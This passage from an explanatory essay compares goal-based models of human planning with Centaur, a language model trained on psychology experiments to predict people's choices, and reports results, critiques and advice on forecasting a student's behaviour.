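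The model predicts likely actions from a goal, and it can also infer the goal from the actions. To test this inference, the researchers showed eight people ten paths through the maze, six of them inefficient or failed, and asked which gem the agent wanted. The model's answers correlated with people's average answers at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a method that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. When the agent turned back to fetch a key it had passed, people's answers and the model's both changed. The Boltzmann-rational method's answers largely did not, because it treats undoing an earlier step as a fairly likely mistake.

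Five people produced 150 paths themselves, and the model's results on these are better evidence that it is right about how people plan than its agreement with eight people. Three quarters of the way through a path, the model ranked the person's real goal first 79% of the time in the maze, where guessing would give 33%. In a task of stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words, it did so 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. To recover people's goals this well, the model must be giving a reasonable probability to the mistakes they actually make, which forecasting their actions also requires.

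The result depends on assuming roughly the right planner. When simulated agents in the block task judged their distance from the goal more crudely than the model assumed, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. NeurIPS's summary of its reviews, *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents* (2020), lists this dependence on knowing the agent's planning strategy among the reviewers' main concerns. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also treat each goal as final, so their model doesn't distinguish wanting the gem for itself from wanting to sell it. That does no harm in a maze that ends with the gem, but it would matter if someone offered the agent money instead.

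### Predictors without ends

A forecaster can also predict actions without a separate model of people's ends, by learning directly from what people have done. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built such a model, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They converted 160 psychological experiments, covering about 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices, into text and trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict the choices. The text may include what participants were trying to earn, but no separate part of Centaur represents what a person wants.

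The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average prediction error for them was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each task. This means Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments.

Centaur also did well when the task changed. In an experiment with three options, it typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 66%, after training on versions with two options and with more than three. The psychologists' model gave them about 38%, hardly better than the 33% for guessing, although it was built around learning from rewards. Building the right kind of goal into a model evidently doesn't guarantee that it will generalise. But the participants' aim was the same as before,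 so this experiment doesn't show what Centaur would predict if the aim disappeared. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on logical reasoning, which they had left out of the training entirely. It beat the original language model but typically gave people's actual answers a probability of only about 19%.

In these tests, Centaur saw everything a person had done so far before predicting the next choice. Forecasting the student's whole week is harder, because each prediction has to build on earlier predictions. When the researchers let Centaur run on its own choices in three tasks, it behaved fairly similarly to people. In one task, it scored 54.1 on average and people scored 52.8. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) compared Centaur with task-specific models on both predicting and generating behaviour, and concluded that it can't yet stand in for human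 participants.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) has more encouraging results. AI agents developed theories from 50 experiments on participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested the theories in ten experiments with real people, and report that theories developed this way can hold for humans.

Other critics accept Centaur's predictions but dispute what they mean. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not a mind had produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes the inference that a model that matches people's behaviour also shares something of how they think. These are strong objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, and an observer who wants to know why the student studies should take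 them seriously. A forecaster who only wants to know whether she will study tomorrow can ignore them, as long as tomorrow's conditions are similar to those in the data.

*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes that such models are general. It describes a Centaur experiment as a string of text that starts with instructions and grows by one response at a time. The student's evening doesn't come with instructions, and somebody would have to decide what to write down. If the description leaves out the email that cancelled the exam, the prediction can't reflect it.

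Centaur's training also makes it better at predicting people than artificial agents. In a study of economic games, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy, but the responses of an artificial agent with matched statistics with only 35% accuracy. The people in the original study also predicted the artificial agent less accurately than they predicted humans. To predict an AI system, a forecaster would need records of that system's behaviour.

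### Which forecast to use

For an ordinary evening in the middle of term, the student's own record or a predictor like Centaur should predict her actions better than reasoning from her values. Either one captures tiredness, routine and the weekly film night without anybody having to name them, and isn't affected by errors about her ends.

When something separates the means from the end, an account of her ends should predict her actions better than her record does, because the record contains few or no such evenings. But that account assumes she plans, so the observer should first check that she isn't acting from habit. If she is, her record gives the right prediction.

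The kind of planner to add depends on where she is likely to go wrong:

| Situation | What to add to her ends |
|---|---|
| The effort comes now and the benefit later | How she discounts, and whether she foresees her own lapses |
| The rules have changed, or she is new to the task | What she believes her actions lead to |
| Success takes many steps in the right order | How far ahead she plans |
| One option is better by a wide margin | Often nothing |

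When the observer can't tell which of these applies, they should forecast a range of actions. If the evidence fits both hyperbolic and exponential discounting, the observer should say that the student may or may not study tonight, and that she very probably won't if the college cancels the exam.

The two approaches can also correct each other. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes how Centaur's researchers improved a simpler, readable model by finding choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the simpler model got wrong. They continued until the readable model predicted as well as Centaur in that task. An observer could do the same for the student. If a model trained on her record predicts that she will stay in on Thursdays and an account based on the exam does not, the account is missing something about Thursdays, perhaps a habit, a false belief about a deadline, or something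 else she wants.
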